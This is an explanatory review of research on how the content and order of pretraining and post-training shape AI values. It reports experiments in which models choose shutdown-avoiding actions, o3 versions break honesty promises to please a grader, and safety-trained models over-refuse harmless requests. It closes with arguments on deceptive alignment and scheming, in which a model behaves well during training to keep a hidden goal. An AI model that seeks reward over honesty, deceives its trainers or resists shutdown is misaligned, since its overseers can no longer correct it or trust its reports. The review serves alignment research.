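Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns to predict such text may act the same way when told it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI took the action its designers would want, and in the other's it did the opposite.

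The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
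|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. Rates of 45% and 51% could both come from a model with no strong tendency either way.

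All four models then had the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a model trains on pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), to lower

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with additional good examples.

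The documents also worked when added late. When Tice and colleagues used them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, 15.2% of the final model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when the documents were used throughout. The late version used less than a tenth as many documents.

These are single runs, because each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse by people, not AIs seeking power. Training aimed at the behavior in the test might have closed more of the gap.

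### Bad examples before the correction

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct. When such documents were added only late in training, however, the extra misalignment persisted after post-training.

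Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had found something similar with toxic language. They pretrained models of about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test.

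| Correction | Clean pretraining text | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse but made every correction more effective. A network has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues found that, in a tiny network, a concept's direction overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of that concept. When the overlap is smaller, a trainer can suppress the concept with less damage to the others.

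This resembles productive failure, in which students benefit more from an explanation after seeing flawed solutions. But it's only a loose counterpart to exploration-first training, because the toxic text was mixed in throughout pretraining and the correction always came afterwards. The experiment varied the training data, not the order of training. Adding toxic text also helped only up to a point, since toxicity after DPO was lowest with 15% toxic text and rose again at 20%.

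In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of these interventions in models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. They added material made from harmful web pages to the training of three models, either from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. This material included versions of the pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Until it was added, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

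With ordinary text generation, models that started on the material after 20% or 60% of training complied with the fewest harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with the most. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, starting at 20% worked best. A method called SafeBeam generates ten continuations at once and repeatedly drops those likely to lead to a marker for unsafe content. With SafeBeam, including the material from the beginning generally worked best instead, probably because the model had more training on what the marker meant.

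A model that started earlier also got more safety material. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount can't explain their results, because more material didn't consistently make the models safer. But in the 4chan experiment, where the timing stayed the same, an intermediate amount also worked best. So the advantage of starting at 20% could come from the amount rather than the timing. A better test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only the timing.

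### The last lesson before fine-tuning

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

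At this point the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then used DPO to make them more helpful, which also weakened their refusals. They measured this weakening as the refusal rate before DPO minus the rate after it.

They also tested the effect of order by training two copies on safety text and a second collection of web text, one copy in each order. The table gives the loss in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

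| Text before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |

The last two rows are good evidence that order has an effect, because the texts, the number of tokens and all the later training were the same. The 15-point difference remained after identical fine-tuning. But this result is evidence against the idea that early values persist, because safety text protected refusals when it came last, and 500 million later tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit.

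The same difference between web and safety text appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues rewarded two copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text.

If one model is barely inclined to refuse a request and another is strongly inclined, a test that counts refusals can give both the same score, but a small change in the weights will make only the first start complying. The safety text may have strengthened the inclination to refuse. Imitation of refusal phrases is a less likely explanation, because a collection of writing about AI values contained more of those phrases and gave no consistent protection.

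The model with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The first model seems to have kept a habit of refusing, more than an ability to judge harm. The protection also faded as the same 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. The average benefit was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion (less than the variation between runs) and 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

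### Preference training and reinforcement learning in both orders

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied opinions instead of refusals. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on various mixtures of the two groups' answers. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some were then trained with DPO, some with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and some with both, in either order.

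The researchers measured how far the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats and a model agreed with Democrats on 85% of the questions where it sided with either group, it would score +15. A negative score means the model was more balanced than its training. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups.

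| Stages | Reworded training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On familiar questions, reversing the order of DPO and GRPO changed the score by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters, but their design doesn't isolate the effect of order. Only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture of opinions, so reversing the stages also changed which method taught the imbalance. In the two-stage models, DPO exaggerated the imbalance by 7.7 points more than GRPO did, which is nearly the whole 8.5-point difference. On new questions, the two orders differed by only 1.5 points.

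A second experiment tested whether later training can remove an opinion. The researchers fine-tuned a model to have a political leaning, then trained it further on different mixtures of answers. More fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed any leaning. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the model stayed close to its original leaning, and removing a strong leaning required a mixture in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. With GRPO, some strong leanings survived every mixture. The learning rate may explain much of the difference between methods, since it was 40 times higher in fine-tuning than in DPO and GRPO.

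An early opinion can also affect how a model responds to later training, even after the model appears to have lost it. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone through three stages and fine-tuned them on the other group's answers. Models that had leaned the same way in their first and last stages switched sides on 25 to 28% of the questions. Models that had changed sides during training switched on 83% if they had started out Republican and 62% if they had started out Democratic. Two models can therefore express the same opinions but differ in how easily further training changes those opinions, much like the models with equal refusal rates.

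### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning usually comes last and can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 post-training runs, found that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behavior after reinforcement learning, though some behaviors became much more or less common. Predictions improved when they combined how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earned than the alternatives.

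At this stage, a model might learn to work out what its grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward. This normally looks the same as doing what users want, because a good grader rewards that. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

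The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
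| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice was often explicit in the late version's written reasoning. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later models had simply become better at learning from documents.

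The experiment shows what more reinforcement learning did to one model, but it doesn't compare two training orders. The effect also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

### Why varied training may not help

Varied training helped the maze and CoinRun agents because their proxy goals failed in some of the new levels. But a model that correctly infers what its grader will score highly gets full reward in every training environment, however varied. Højmark and colleagues point out that widening the range of training situations may therefore not be enough to remove this strategy.

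*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental finding. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

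A small calculation shows how variety in training environments could favor reward-seeking. Suppose a model can earn reward in two ways. One is a narrow habit that works in a single environment. Each environment has its own such habit, which the model starts out using 10% of the time. The other is working out what the grader wants, which works in every environment but happens only once in a million attempts. All other attempts earn nothing.

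Assume that training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by the same factor at every step, and by e²⁰ (about 485 million) if it is reinforced throughout the run. With n equally common environments, each habit gets only 1/n of the training. The final weights are

habit: 0.1 × e^(20/n)  and  grader: 0.000001 × e²⁰.

| Number of environments | Attempts using the narrow habit | Attempts aimed at the grader |
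|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% |
| 4 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Every row has the same amount of training. When training is varied, each narrow habit gets only a small share of it, while the general strategy benefits from all of it. The exact numbers mean little, because real training slows down once a model succeeds.

The same reasoning applies to sincerely trying to do what users want, which also works everywhere. Variety can eliminate narrow proxies, but if the grader is always right, sincere effort and grader-seeking earn the same reward, so variety doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose sincere effort starts out 1,000 times more common. In this model, grader-seeking could still overtake it by the end of the run if the grader's mistakes made grader-seeking grow about 35% faster.

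The outcome then depends partly on how common each strategy is when reinforcement learning begins. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* points out that reinforcement can't make a trait more common if none of the model's answers show it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also explores how a model's starting point changes the effect of reinforcement learning, including cases where an already common strategy gains most. This is a reason to care about values in pretraining even if later stages can change them. Nobody has yet shown that pretraining on examples of well-behaved AIs makes a model less likely to seek reward after long reinforcement learning.

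### Understanding the goal before having one

The order in which a model acquires abilities may matter most for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its designers didn't intend. It behaves well in training so that they won't change that goal, and plans to pursue it later. This requires both a goal that extends beyond the current task and situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model in training and how training affects it.

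In a 2023 post, a writer using the name DavidW argued that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default, largely because of the order in which models learn things. A language model learns what people mean by honesty or helpfulness in pretraining, before anyone trains it to pursue long-term goals. When goal-directed training begins, the model already has a concept of the intended goal, and training can attach its motivation directly to that concept because this earns reward immediately. By the time the model could plan to deceive its trainers, it should already have the right goal and no reason to deceive them.

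Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had argued the opposite in 2022. If path dependence is high, a model may pick up rough proxy goals early in training. Once it understands the training process, training can correct the proxies one at a time, or the model can keep them and behave well as a means to an end. Either change earns more reward, but the second may be quicker, and afterwards training would do little to correct the proxies. If path dependence is low, the order hardly matters, and the result depends on which kind of model training favors overall. Hubinger thinks this could be a deceptive one, because so many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training.

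The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined both sides in a 2023 report. In one route to deception he describes, a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands its situation. Learning the intended goal first would block this route. In another, the model already understands its situation, and training gives it a long-term goal because such a goal motivates it to earn reward. Learning the intended goal early might not prevent this, since training could still replace it. But Carlsmith also doubts that behaving well would reliably protect a model's goal from further training. If it wouldn't, the model would have less reason to deceive. He put the probability of such scheming at about 25% for advanced models trained with ordinary methods.

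DavidW is probably right that models can understand the intended goal early, since Tice and colleagues' models could tell good behavior from bad well enough to choose good behavior before any post-training. But the same pretraining text describes how developers train and test AI systems, so situational awareness may develop at the same time.

The weaker premise is that training will make a model pursue the goal it understands. The late version of o3 apparently understood honesty well enough to keep its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader would reward this, but it usually broke the promise when it believed otherwise. Understanding the goal didn't ensure that the model adopted it. This isn't a direct counterexample, because DavidW's estimate deliberately excludes models that just seek reward, and the test can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one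 protecting some other goal.

The argument also holds only if good early values survive later training. Lu and colleagues found that brief training on web text removed the benefit of earlier training on safety text, while the survey models kept traces of opinions they no longer expressed. So early values can fade or persist, depending on the later training. None of these experiments involved a model known to be acting to prevent training from changing its goal, which is the case where Hubinger expects early goals to last.
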